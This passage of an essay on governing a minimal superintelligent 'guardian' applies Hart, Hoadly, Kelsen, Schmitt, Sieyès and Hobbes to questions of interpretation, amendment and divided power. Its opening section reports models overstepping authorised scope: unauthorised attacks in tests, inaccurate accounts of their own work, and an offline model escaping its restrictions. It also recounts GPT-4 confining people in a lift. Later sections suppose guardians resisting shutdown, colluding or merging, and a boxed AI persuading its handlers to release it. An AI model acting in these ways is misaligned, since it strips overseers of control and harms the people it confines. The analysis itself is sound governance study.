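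Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees of this kind. This condition is right but demanding, because evidence that the watchman had behaved well so far would not meet it. Forethought admits that nobody can yet achieve the perfect reliability it wants, but hopes that backups, error correction and verified software may eventually make it possible.

### Models that go beyond their authorised scope

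Present AI systems are far from meeting Forethought's condition. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also described its own actions less accurately than its predecessor had.

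According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved in other ways, becoming better at complex tasks and less likely to give up before finishing them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to let a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. A guardian's designers would face a more serious version of this difficulty, since its obstacles would include people trying to hide captives from it.

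Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated computer networks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which was given a smaller set of tests. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its scope but took it anyway, justifying it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden, as a human official who wanted more power might well do.

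In a separate incident on 20 September, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to be working offline found a gap in its restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and about two and a half hours later the training run had stopped.

These cases are relevant to all three claims about a guardian. The barrier meant to make a certain action impossible for the offline model had a hole. GPT-6 Astra recognised a limit and did not keep to it. GPT-6.1 Astra gave inaccurate accounts of its work, which would make it harder to verify what it had done. Together, the cases are good evidence that companies cannot yet reliably keep a capable model within its authorised scope, and that a newer model may be worse at staying within scope than an older one.

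These failures are much weaker evidence about what engineers might build later, and they don't show that restraint is impossible for an AI. The institute ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, in a simulation that the model may have recognised as one. Both Astra models were general assistants designed to finish long tasks with little help, and OpenAI had not yet found out why the newer one had got worse. A guardian's builders might use quite different techniques and spend decades testing the result.

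But a run of good results would not show that a guardian was safe either. If an AI passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After a thousand clean tests, it might still fail three times in a thousand. To expect fewer than one failure among a hundred billion watchmen, Forethought would need a failure rate below one in a hundred billion, and showing that by testing alone would take about 300 billion clean tests.

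The tests would also have to resemble the situations that matter. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that testers may be unable to produce some situations, and that an AI could behave badly only in those. For a guardian, the most important situation is the day it can actually defeat everyone. Until then, testers can only simulate it, and they would have to be sure that an AI more capable than they are could not tell the simulation from the real situation.

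## Who decides what the guardian's rules mean

Even if engineers solve all these problems and build a guardian that obeys its mandate perfectly, people will disagree about what words in the mandate such as "harm", "coercion" and "leave" cover. Somebody has to settle those disagreements, and a critic can argue that whoever does so is the real author of the rules.

Benjamin Hoadly, the Bishop of Bangor, made this argument in a sermon before King George I in 1717. He held that whoever has absolute authority to interpret a law is the true lawgiver, not the person who first wrote or spoke it. He was attacking the power of the clergy. By his reasoning, bishops who had the last word on what Christ's laws meant would have taken Christ's place as lawgiver. BiblePortal's *Benjamin Hoadley (Or Hoadly)* quotes his claim that Christ left behind "no interpreters upon whom his subjects are absolutely to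 depend".

The sermon set off a pamphlet war. In *William Law's Defence of Church Principles*, the clergyman William Law pointed out that parents, masters and princes all have authority that isn't absolute. So Hoadly's argument applies only to an interpreter whom nobody can correct. It doesn't apply to an ordinary judge, because a higher court can reverse her and a parliament can rewrite the statutes she interprets, but it might apply to a guardian.

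### Rules with a clear core and an unclear edge

H. L. A. Hart, who argued that a ruler can have legal limits without a second ruler above him, discusses Hoadly's claim in chapter 7 of *The Concept of Law*. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a family car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart thinks all general words have a core of cases on which nearly everyone agrees and an edge, or "penumbra", where people can reasonably differ.

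Better drafting can reduce the number of unclear cases but not eliminate them. Hart thought every lawmaker has two handicaps, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim" (quoted in Caputo 2026, *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, which compares AI models to judges). The people who banned vehicles from the park never imagined electric toy cars, so they never decided whether quiet paths matter more than children's fun. When a child turns up with a toy car, somebody has to decide that for them.

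A guardian's mandate would have the same problem.

| Word in the mandate | Clear case | Unclear case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Guards beat a prisoner | Parents teach a child that she is damned |
| Coercion | A father locks the door | A father says he will never speak to his daughter again if she goes |
| Leave | A woman boards a flight to another country | A woman gives up the village's faith but wants to keep her house there |

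Two rules can also conflict, or neither may apply. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that somebody has to use discretion unless every principle favours the same answer. For example, if a girl of fifteen asked to move to a community that marries girls off at fifteen, her exit right might require the guardian to let her go, while the harm floor might require it to stop her.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) describe a small version of such a conflict in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift, under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or, through inaction, let them come to harm. The model learned that a deadly virus was spreading outside and that the government had ordered everyone to stay where they were. When a couple insisted on going down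 to the lobby, it locked them in the lift for their own safety. It let them out only after hearing that some time had passed, reasoning that further confinement might do more harm than good. GPT-4 was still obeying the first law, because the law's wording allowed the reading of "harm" that led it to confine the couple.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted that a rule's words settle even the core cases. He imagined patriots wanting to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle, but the people who wrote the ban were probably not thinking of memorials. As Schauer explained in 2008, Fuller meant that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without understanding its purpose. If he was right, a guardian would have to use judgment in every case. But park keepers turn away ordinary cars without thinking about purposes, and most of a guardian's cases would probably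 be just as plain.

Pomona College's *Hart on Judicial Interpretation* explains that some jurists, the legal realists, went further and concluded that laws cannot be rules. Hart thought that both they and Hoadly went too far. In a cricket match, the scorer's ruling is final, but he still has a scoring rule to apply, and the players can see when he gets it wrong. If the score were whatever he announced, they would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". A guardian that obeyed its mandate perfectly would be like an honest scorer, and would make no law in the core cases.

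In unclear cases, Hoadly's claim is much harder to escape, because the rule does not supply an answer. Ronald Dworkin, Hart's most famous critic, thought legal principles still bind a judge in such cases, and Shiner argues that Hart's own metaphors left him open to this criticism. The dispute matters less for a guardian than for legal theory. Even if every unclear case has a right answer, people will disagree about what it is, and the guardian's answer will be the one that takes effect.

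### A hundred thousand rulings a year

The more unclear cases a guardian has to decide, the more law it would make. Suppose it handles 10 million claims a year, roughly one for every 800 people on Earth, and 1% of them are unclear. It would then make 100,000 rulings on unclear cases a year, or about 270 a day. If a human panel could settle one case a day and sat 250 days a year, the world would need 400 panels to keep up.

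Precedent would reduce the work. If the 100,000 cases fell into 1,000 kinds, one ruling could settle each kind. But each ruling would then apply to about a hundred cases in its first year and many more later, so it would look even more like a statute.

The 1% is an illustration, and the true share could well be higher, because people who know that the guardian always wins the clear cases will stop contesting them and turn to borderline ones. A village that can no longer lock up its daughters might instead tell them that their leaving would kill their grandmother.

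### How far AI models differ over one text

AI companies already face this problem on a small scale. They write long documents about how their models should behave and use AI models to judge whether answers comply. Researchers have tested how well these judges agree.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph with no caveats telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by half. Twelve leading models answered, and their answers diverged substantially on over 70,000 of the requests. This is weak evidence about rules, because the models came from four companies that do not all train on the same document.

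A second test is closer to a guardian's situation. Zhang and colleagues gave three models OpenAI's full Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, and asked them whether 5,000 answers complied. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Each pair of models agreed on between 68% and 77% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

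The judges o3 and Claude disagreed about an answer that provided a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, as the parent had asked. o3 passed it because it contained no falsehoods. Claude failed it because leaving out well-established theories makes a curriculum inaccurate. A guardian that had to teach children about the outside world, or check what their parents taught them, would repeatedly have to decide whether an omission made the teaching inaccurate.

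Zhang and colleagues chose difficult requests, so their judges probably disagreed more than they would over everyday ones. But He and colleagues found plenty of disagreement over ordinary chatbot conversations too. They took 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and asked five other models to apply them one at a time. For 20 of the rules, the five verdicts were split in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that answers must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, they were split in more than 85%. A treaty drafter would avoid wording that vague, but "harm" and "coercion" are not much more precise.

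Some of the disagreement is noise. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) reports that different models applying the same principle agreed 73% of the time, but a single model agreed with itself only about 81% of the time. AI models had written the principles to explain people's preferences between answers, so the exact figures would not carry over to a treaty. Averaging many runs could remove this noise from a guardian's rulings, but not a consistent preference for one reading over another.

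Disagreement between models also does not prove that a text is badly written. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) note that models may disagree because their makers trained them differently, and that a real flaw stays hidden if every model handles it the same way. They checked the text of the Model Spec directly and confirmed five conflicts among its 405 rules. In one, a user asks a model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error, and to return only the code. Under one rule, the model should leave everything else unchanged, and under another, the code should run. The method may have missed other conflicts, but the result suggests that direct contradictions are a smaller problem than unclear words.

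AI judges seem better at comparing than at deciding where a limit lies. In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) had three judges score the same answers. All three ranked the models that had written the answers in the same order, but one model's compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied by as much as 0.22 depending on the judge. A guardian would have little use for a ranking of villages, because it has to decide whether a particular village has broken the rules.

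A short mandate does seem to help, though even two rules leave a lot of inconsistency. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six models on 500 conversations and a simplified list of 57 rules from the Model Spec. They compared each model's verdict on a whole list with the verdict implied by its rulings on each rule separately. With two rules, the verdicts conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations, and with all 57 in 40% to 80%. When the models saw the whole list, they were nearly always more lenient, and all six were less likely to find a breach of the rule against pursuing goals beyond those an AI has been given, the rule that a guardian's critics care about most.

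Writing the mandate in formal logic would move the problem of interpretation to the translation stage. A computer can apply a formal rule without any doubt about its meaning, but only because whoever translated the rule has already chosen a reading. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compared nine AI-written formal versions of ten provisions of EU law and searched for cases on which they gave different results. Some of the differences matched real controversies among legal commentators.

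Designers can reduce the disagreement before anyone signs the mandate. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) proposes asking many raters whether a rule permits or prohibits each of a set of cases, and scoring the rule by how much they disagree. Governments could test a draft mandate this way and rewrite the most ambiguous rules. He et al. found that rewriting rules and telling judges how to interpret them, for example narrowly or broadly, each made verdicts more consistent, although the effect depended on the rule.

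A superhuman guardian might be far more consistent than any of these models, but even if it always read "coercion" the same way, it would still have chosen that reading over others the text allowed. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that an AI's answer about a disputed legal term can displace the competing readings that the case depends on, while looking like a plain statement of fact. People would then have little chance to contest a choice they did not know the guardian had made.

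### Schmitt and Kelsen on who guards a constitution

In 1931, two leading German-speaking jurists argued about whether an interpreter of this kind is a political ruler. Germany's Weimar Republic was in crisis, and they disagreed about who should protect its constitution.

Carl Schmitt, in *The Guardian of the Constitution*, argued that a court should not settle disputes about what the constitution means. In his view, a court's proper work is to apply a rule with a settled meaning to a set of facts. A court that settles a dispute about the meaning itself is deciding what the constitution will be, which is a political decision even if judges make it. Schmitt wanted the guardian to be the president, whom the whole people had elected.

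Hans Kelsen, who had helped to draft Austria's constitution and had sat on its constitutional court, replied the same year in *Who Should Be the Guardian of the Constitution?* He accepted that such a court has political power but denied that this makes it unusual, because all application of law involves some choice. If a statute sets a sentence of between one and five years, the judge who chooses three has decided something the statute left open. Making law and applying it differ only in degree. Annulling a law is also a far smaller power than making one, because a parliament can choose among countless possible statutes, while a court can only strike down the one in front of it, on grounds that the constitution supplies. Kelsen advised anyone who feared the court's power to write precise rules and leave out slogans such as "freedom" and "justice".

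He also objected that a president is often a party to the disputes he would have to judge. Events supported him. In February 1933, President Hindenburg signed the emergency decree that suspended basic rights and helped Hitler become a dictator, though no court stopped Hitler either.

Kelsen's argument about human courts is stronger than Schmitt's, but Schmitt's point still applies when it is unclear how a guardian's rules apply. If the guardian decides that shunning a daughter is coercion, it settles a political question for every strict religious community in the world. Kelsen's reply makes this less alarming, because the guardian would forbid only one practice. The community could still choose its own schools, prayers and marriage customs.

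The reply works best for a guardian that only forbids. A guardian that also had to guarantee every child a basic education would have to decide what that education includes, which is much closer to making law than to annulling it.

A guardian would also be harder for other people to correct than Kelsen's court was. After the Austrian court's rulings on the remarriage of Catholics angered conservatives, a constitutional reform in 1929 replaced its judges, and Kelsen lost his seat the following year. This was a shabby way to treat a court, but it shows that the court was never an absolute interpreter in Hoadly's sense. An unbeatable guardian would be an absolute interpreter unless its designers gave the final say to somebody else.

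### Who would settle the unclear cases

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman suggests a few ways to decide what the guardian's rules mean. The negotiators would explicitly compromise on the cases they could foresee. For the rest, he imagines a court-like body of humans, AIs, or humans with AI assistants. He leaves open how to appoint its members, but thinks the powers could find a reasonable compromise.

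If the guardian obeys such a panel, the final say moves from the machine to the panel's majority. This is better in some ways, since people can question the members, read their reasons and replace them when their terms end. But the panel would also command an unbeatable enforcer. Suppose the panel rules, by three votes to two, that "harm" includes blasphemy. If the guardian enforces the ruling, three people have made a law for the whole world by calling it an interpretation. If it refuses because the ruling plainly contradicts the mandate, the guardian has the final say again, because it decides which rulings plainly contradict the mandate.

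The guardian would have the same power over which cases reach the panel. It would refer only the unclear ones, and it can be hard to tell which those are. The designers could let anyone who disagreed with the guardian appeal, but this would mean many more hearings. Even then, a panel could review an urgent case only after the guardian had acted. If somebody in a laboratory were about to release a virus, the guardian would have to decide on its own whether that person was a terrorist or a vaccine researcher.

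Neyman also suggests that the guardian could settle ambiguities itself by simulating a panel of particular people and working out what they would agree on. This would be fast enough for 100,000 cases a year, and designers could test it by asking the real people to decide some of the cases. But if the simulation matched the real panel 95% of the time, the guardian would still make 5,000 rulings a year that the panel would have rejected, and nobody would know which ones. Once the members had died, designers could no longer test it on new cases. Real members can also change their minds when they meet a claimant. The guardian's model of the panel, and whoever had chosen its members, would ultimately determine what the rules mean.

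He also suggests that the guardian do what a fair bargain between the world powers would require, in proportion to how much power they have, though he adds that this probably needs better specification. It does, because "fair" and "power" are at least as unclear as "coercion". A country with a huge population and a small economy would have a lot of power by one measure and little by another. Counting armies would be especially odd, because the guardian would have made them useless against each other. A bargain among governments would also give no weight to the daughter in Alexander's story, because she has no power. The guardian would again have the final say, because it would choose how to measure power.

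Designers could avoid this machinery by telling the guardian not to act when a rule is unclear. This resembles the principle that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour, and it fits a minimal mandate. It would also make the guardian less likely to do harm by mistake, for example by demolishing the wrong building. But when the guardian does not act, the outcome depends on which party is stronger. If a father uses threats to keep his daughter at home, and it is unclear whether those threats count as coercion, the guardian would not stop him.

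The default would also reward people for making their conduct hard to classify. Control of Taiwan could depend on it. China claims the island, which governs itself, and one of Neyman's readers asked what would happen if the Chinese government sent police officers there to arrest people. Suppose the negotiators could not agree on the exception for Taiwan that Neyman would reluctantly accept, so the mandate simply forbids invading sovereign states. It is unclear whether Taiwan is a sovereign state and whether arrests by foreign police are an invasion, so the guardian does nothing. If Taiwan cannot resist, China takes the island, just as it would have under an explicit exception.

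The guardian's clear rules could put Taiwan at a further disadvantage. By the time the police landed, the guardian would already have stopped Taiwan from building a powerful AI or a biological weapon to deter them. It might also turn back an American fleet coming to help, if the fleet's mission looked more like an invasion than the arrests did.

The opposite default, under which the guardian keeps things as they are until a panel rules, would not be neutral either. The police would have to leave, and while the panel was deadlocked, Taiwan would be protected like a sovereign state even though nobody had decided that it was one.

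A more promising default is to risk whichever mistake people can undo more easily. Suppose the guardian takes the daughter to a safe place for a month while a panel hears her case. If the panel finds that nobody coerced her, she can go home. But if the guardian leaves her where she is and she was a captive, she may never get another chance to ask. This default helps less with Taiwan. People on the island would say that they could never undo a Chinese takeover, Beijing would say that each year of protection made the separation more permanent, and the guardian would have to decide which of them was right.

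## Whether a guardian can be amended, divided or retired

If a guardian keeps getting such questions wrong, people will want to change its rules or switch it off. Its designers face a dilemma because the guardian holds final power unless people can overrule it. If they can, those people hold final power, and anyone who gains control of them also controls the guardian.

If a committee of nine can change the guardian's mandate by majority vote, a would-be dictator who bribes or blackmails five members commands a force that nobody can defeat. Someone who takes over an ordinary parliament still has to worry about mutinies and foreign armies. Designers therefore need a way for people to correct the guardian without handing it to the first group that captures the amendment process.

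### Amendment by agreement

Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* would let only a consensus of the major powers change or retire the watchman. By Hobbes's reasoning, the powers would then be sovereign, because they could limit the watchman. In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*, Hobbes gives the example of Sparta, where kings led the armies but the ephors, the magistrates who supervised them, were sovereign.

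A consensus rule makes the guardian hard to capture, because a would-be dictator has to win over every major power, but it also makes the guardian hard to correct. If each power has a 90% chance of accepting a sensible amendment, and they decide independently, five powers will pass it 59% of the time and twenty only 12%. A country that benefits from a mistake can keep it indefinitely by withholding its consent. One of Neyman's readers points out that negotiations over ending the arrangement would depend on what happened if they failed. Under Neyman's rule the watchman would carry on, so countries that were happy with it could refuse to bargain.

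Neyman does not want the procedure to name the United States and China, because both may be unimportant a century from now. People could then end up like Europeans living under an old treaty that still gave the Vatican a great deal of power. But without a list of names, the guardian would have to work out which countries were major powers, and therefore who could overrule it. It would also influence the answer by deciding who may build powerful AIs. The safeguard could disappear if countries formed a world government, which Neyman's watchman would allow as long as nobody coerced them. There would then be only one major power, and a faction that captured it could rewrite the mandate alone.

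Forethought's watchmen would accept updates from "legitimate authorities", which include more than voters. Somebody who discovered a new way of destroying the universe could also send the details to every watchman. This gives power to anyone the watchmen believe, even though the message looks like a routine security update. For example, if a forger convinced them that large telescopes could destroy the universe, they would close every observatory.

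A vote by everyone would be slow. Forethought assumes that news would take two million years to reach Earth from the Andromeda galaxy, so sending out a proposal, collecting the votes and announcing the result would take about six million years. Most galaxies are much farther away. It is also unclear who should vote. Forethought imagines people running copies of human minds on computers, and if each copy had a vote, the side with the most computers might win.

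Forethought acknowledges that a code too hard to update could stop moral progress, and that rogue actors could rewrite one that is too easy to update. However hard the designers made the code to update, final power would lie with the authority that the watchmen recognise. Calling that authority "legitimate" does not specify which one it is, so the designers would have to write a test for identifying it before the first probe left.

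### An end date, or no force at all

An end date avoids one weakness of amendment, because nobody has to agree before the guardian stops. Suppose it switches itself off after thirty years unless all the major powers renew it. One major power could then end the guardian by doing nothing, whereas under Neyman's rule a country's inaction could keep it running. However, any major power could also threaten to let the guardian lapse unless it got what it wanted.

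Hobbes discusses temporary rulers, including Roman dictators, in the same chapter. He says that if people know who can appoint the next ruler when the term ends, that person or assembly was sovereign all along. If nobody else can, the ruler has a duty to arrange a successor himself, to save his subjects from civil war, and he was an absolute sovereign from the start.

A guardian might reason in the same way. If it had a duty to keep the peace, and good evidence that war would break out a week after it shut down, it would have a motive to stay on or build a replacement. To prevent this, its designers would have to make it give the end date priority over the peace. Hobbes also observes that assemblies have lost their power to temporary rulers more often than infant kings have lost theirs to regents. A well-built machine might be more reliable than Julius Caesar, who became dictator for life,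 but nobody could force it to shut down before its last day.

The day after the guardian retired would be dangerous too. It would have spent thirty years stopping people from building rivals, so every major power would start building one at once, and the first to finish could take the guardian's place. An end date therefore suits a guardian meant to buy time, as Neyman's is, but only if people use the time to agree on what comes next.

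Forethought suggests that its watchmen could switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star system and, ideally, the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other. A civilisation that destroyed itself would then leave other galaxies unharmed. On some plausible theories of cosmology, the vast majority of people would live after the watchmen had switched off. The proposal is a good answer to the worry that the surveillance would never end, though it offers little to the people who live before then. Forethought also admits that, once the watchmen were gone, nothing would prevent astronomical suffering.

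A guardian with no force, as in the version of Neyman's watchman that relies on diplomacy, would leave final power with governments. They could ignore its advice, although it might be so persuasive that they seldom did. Bostrom once suggested that a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer and limited to text might talk its handlers into releasing it. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann doubt that people are so gullible and suggest testing this with experiments. Those handlers would know they were supposed to refuse, whereas presidents would consult a diplomatic guardian because they wanted its advice. Even so, this design escapes the dilemma only by giving up enforcement.

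### Supreme in operation, subordinate in origin

Amendment and expiry both assume that a guardian can be stronger than its makers and still be their servant. The French clergyman Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès developed a theory of government that explains how this is possible. In *What is the third estate?* (1789), he asked who could settle a dispute about France's constitution. The king had summoned the Estates-General, an assembly in which the clergy, the nobility and everyone else traditionally had one collective vote each. The clergy and nobility, by Sieyès's count fewer than 200,000 of about 26 million people, would therefore control two of the three votes. The privileged argued that the constitution required this arrangement.

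Sieyès answered that a constitution binds the government but not the nation that made it. He distinguished the constituent power, which makes a constitution, from the constituted powers, such as a legislature, which the constitution creates. A constituted power may have great authority over citizens, but it cannot change the terms on which it received that authority.

A guardian fits this distinction well, because it may be supreme in carrying out its mandate without having any right to change the terms. It can therefore be supreme in operation and subordinate in origin without contradiction. But Sieyès would have disliked Neyman's amendment rule, because he denied that a nation can tie itself to one procedure. Like Hobbes, he thought that a contract with oneself binds nobody. He added that a nation should not tie itself even if it could, since a tyrant would need only a "momentary success"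 to impose a procedure that left people unable to express their will. A guardian that resisted every change except through one agreed procedure would make that danger permanent, because later generations could not replace a bad procedure chosen by the negotiators.

Sieyès had a recent example of a procedure breaking down. In November 1788, George III became insane, and the British politicians Pitt and Fox argued over whether Parliament could appoint a regent with limited powers. Any law needed the king's assent, which he was in no state to give. Sieyès thought that Parliament was incomplete without the king and that the nation should choose special representatives to decide. The king recovered in February, so Parliament did not have to resolve the question. A consensus of major powers could break down in much the same way if one of them had a civil war and two governments claimed its vote.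 Nobody could then amend the mandate until the guardian decided which government to recognise.

Sieyès's remedy is hard to build into a machine. He says any procedure will do as long as the nation expresses its will, but a guardian would need a way to tell that will from the demands of a large crowd or the result of a rigged referendum. A precise test would be another fixed procedure, and a vague one would let the guardian decide what the nation wanted.

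It would also matter that the makers could no longer compel the guardian. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, Hobbes dismisses the idea that a monarch holds power on conditions, because only the monarch has the force to enforce them. Sieyès's nation had some force of its own, as Parisians showed when they stormed the Bastille in July 1789, but a guardian's makers would have none that mattered. They would keep the right to amend it, and on Hart's account of law their mandate could remain valid indefinitely, but they could use that right only if the guardian obeyed.

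People have overruled a machine whose decisions were supposed to be final. Ethereum is a network of computers that runs programs automatically, on the principle that "code is law". As Peterson and colleagues recount, hackers exploited a bug in one of these programs, The DAO, and took about $60 million worth of Ethereum's currency. In 2016, the community responded by adopting a new version of the system in which the theft had never happened. This was possible because its members owned the computers and chose which software to run. A guardian's makers would lose that ability once the guardian began defending its own computers.

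Peterson and colleagues regret the decision, because users now know that somebody may override the rules after the fact. A guardian that people could amend would raise the same doubt. A village that accepted the mandate because it left religion alone could never be sure that next year's version would leave it alone too.

### Guardians that restrain each other

Designers might instead build several guardians, so that none has final authority. The political scientist Daniel Deudney offers a model for this in *Bounding Power* (2007). Inoguchi's review of the book (2008) explains that Deudney adds a third kind of order, negarchy, to anarchy, where nobody has authority, and hierarchy, where some are subordinate to others. In a negarchy, the members restrain each other and nobody rules. Some restraints come from circumstances, such as a mountain range or a lack of advanced weapons, but people have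 to construct the political ones. Mountains would not keep two superhuman AIs apart, so a negarchy of guardians would depend mostly on political restraints.

Neyman sketches two ways to divide a guardian by task. One AI could guard against biological weapons, another could stop unsafe AIs, and a third could negotiate between countries. Or, following the three branches of the US government, one AI could propose an action, a second could check that the mandate allows it, and a third could carry it out. Computer engineers already use a similar principle. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes seL4, the core of an operating system, which gives each component access only to what it needs, so that a hacker who breaks into one cannot easily reach the others.

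But seL4 can restrain its components because it runs underneath them and controls their access to memory, whereas nothing would run underneath the three guardians. If the third had all the weapons, it could ignore the other two unless the weapons physically required codes from both. If they did, the three would hold final power together, and any one of them could block a rescue by refusing to cooperate.

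If the United States and China could not agree on a single guardian, each might build its own. Neyman suggests that the Chinese guardian could oversee the United States and its allies while the American one oversaw everyone else, including China. The American guardian might then try to stop a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and the Chinese guardian might try to stop the American one from intervening. Neyman leaves open who would settle this. An arbitrator strong enough to impose an answer would be the real guardian. Without one, the two guardians would have to bargain, or the stronger would win. Hobbes would have expected a war, as he did in any country with two final judges. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other during the Cold War, although they had no arbitrator, so a balance of power can sometimes keep the peace.

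Self-improving AIs would find such a balance harder to maintain. Suppose two watchmen start as equals, but one doubles its abilities every six months and the other every seven. After seven years, the first has doubled 14 times and the second 12, so the first is four times as capable. After fourteen years, it is sixteen times as capable. Unless they agree to improve at the same pace, and can check that they are doing so, one will probably become a singleton.

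A reader of Neyman's post would prefer watchmen with completely separate territories, because people could then move to whichever watchman suited them, which they can't do under a singleton. The reader expects little risk of war and welcomes some watchmen being lax, as a protection against global totalitarianism. But an engineered virus released in a lax territory would spread beyond its border. Leaving would also be hardest where people most needed to leave. If a watchman refused to let anyone out of its territory, only another watchman could free them, and only by risking a war.

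Peterson and colleagues propose the most divided guardian, a network of automated monitors that would look for weapons, including ones people might one day build molecule by molecule, and would also watch each other. Humans would see nothing unless the monitors found something that met criteria agreed in advance. The US National Security Agency once tried a version of this in a program called Thinthread, which kept personal data encrypted until a judge found probable cause to connect someone with serious crime. The agency cancelled it just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually adopted a similar system without those protections.

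In the proposed network, the other monitors would take immediate physical action against any that malfunctioned. No single monitor would be sovereign, but Peterson and colleagues expect the complete system to have "an effective monopoly of force", so a village would be as powerless against it as against a single machine. The monitors would form a negarchy among themselves, while everyone else would live in a hierarchy. Mutual policing would protect people from one bad monitor but not from a bad majority, which could treat the honest monitors as the malfunctioning ones.

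It is also unclear how the world could get there. Peterson and colleagues want every side to deploy the network simultaneously, because this would require the least trust in any one institution. But a country that was ready first might attack instead, and its rivals, fearing this, might attack even earlier. Peterson and colleagues admit they see no simple answer. Inoguchi raises a similar objection to Deudney, asking how the world could reach such an order without too much violence or too rigid a hierarchy.

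### Watchmen that stop restraining each other

Even if the powers did set up two watchmen, they would need to keep them from merging. The American and Chinese watchmen would both aim to keep the peace, and each might see the other as the greatest threat to it, which merging would remove. They might be better at merging than human governments because, as *Multipolar AI is Underrated* explains, programs that can read each other's code may be able to verify in advance how the other will respond. This could help them avoid a war, but it could equally help them conspire. If they merged, the world would have a single guardian with a mandate that no government had approved.

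The watchmen could also stop restraining each other without merging, if each agreed to leave the other's half of the world alone. Another of Neyman's readers mentions the Treaty of Tordesillas, by which Spain and Portugal divided the newly discovered lands outside Europe in 1494, and notes that the rest of the world almost completely ignored it. England and France could do so because they had their own ships, but India and Brazil would have no watchman with which to defy an agreement between the American and Chinese watchmen.

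Designers could make collusion harder by giving one watchman the sole task of exposing the others. They could also have rival teams build the watchmen in very different ways, so that a single trick or flaw would be less likely to affect them all.

### Ten designs instead of one

Using many designs guards against the single shared bug that worries Forethought, but it also makes it more likely that at least one design is flawed. Suppose again that each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw and that the flaws are independent. With n designs, the chance that all are flawed is 0.01ⁿ, and the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

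| Number of designs | Chance that all are flawed | Chance that at least one is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | One in a million | 3.0% |
| 5 | One in ten billion | 4.9% |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 9.6% |

If the harm stays local, the chance that all the designs are flawed matters more. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of being flawed, and a flawed watchman becomes a tyrant over the star systems it guards. With one design, there is a 1% chance that everyone lives under a tyrant. With ten designs, each guarding a tenth of the systems, that chance falls to 10⁻²⁰, but there is a 9.6% chance that at least a tenth of the systems have a tyrant. On average, 1% of systems have a tyrant in both cases, but ten designs make it almost certain that some systems will remain free.

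The 9.6% matters more if one failure can destroy everybody. Ten designs are then nearly ten times as dangerous as one, because people in every system die if any watchman lets somebody destroy the universe. If physics permits such destruction, Forethought should prefer a single design, tested as thoroughly as possible, even though a flaw in it would affect every system at once.

On Earth, ten watchmen could guard the same territory, and the risks would depend on how many had to agree before any of them could act. If all ten had to agree, they would overstep only if all ten were flawed, but there would be a 9.6% chance that at least one was flawed and could block a rescue. If any one could act alone, there would be a 9.6% chance that at least one was flawed and could overstep, but a rescue could be blocked only if all ten were flawed. Under majority rule, at least six would have to be flawed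 for the group to overstep, a chance of about one in five billion. At least five would have to be flawed to block a rescue, a chance of about one in 40 million. Majority rule therefore looks much the best, provided that the flawed watchmen cannot overpower the others.

These figures are too optimistic because real flaws would not be independent. Engineers in different countries read the same research and may make the same mistake. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that all ten designs share a flaw, the chance that all of them are flawed is at least one in a million, which is a hundred trillion times 10⁻²⁰. Forethought would also have every design enforce the same policy. If that policy is wrong, all ten designs will enforce the mistake everywhere, even if they work perfectly, and people will have to find a way to amend the policy.

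## What would make a minimal guardian legitimate

If people may be unable to correct a mistaken policy once a guardian is running, its builders owe them a good reason to accept the guardian beforehand. The builders have to show that it would be legitimate, meaning it would have a right to its power. A kidnapper and a prison guard can both lock a man in a room, but most people think only the guard can have a right to do so.

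Defenders of a minimal guardian can argue that its legitimacy would be unusually easy to establish:

1. People disagree deeply about how to live.
2. A minimal guardian leaves those questions to communities.
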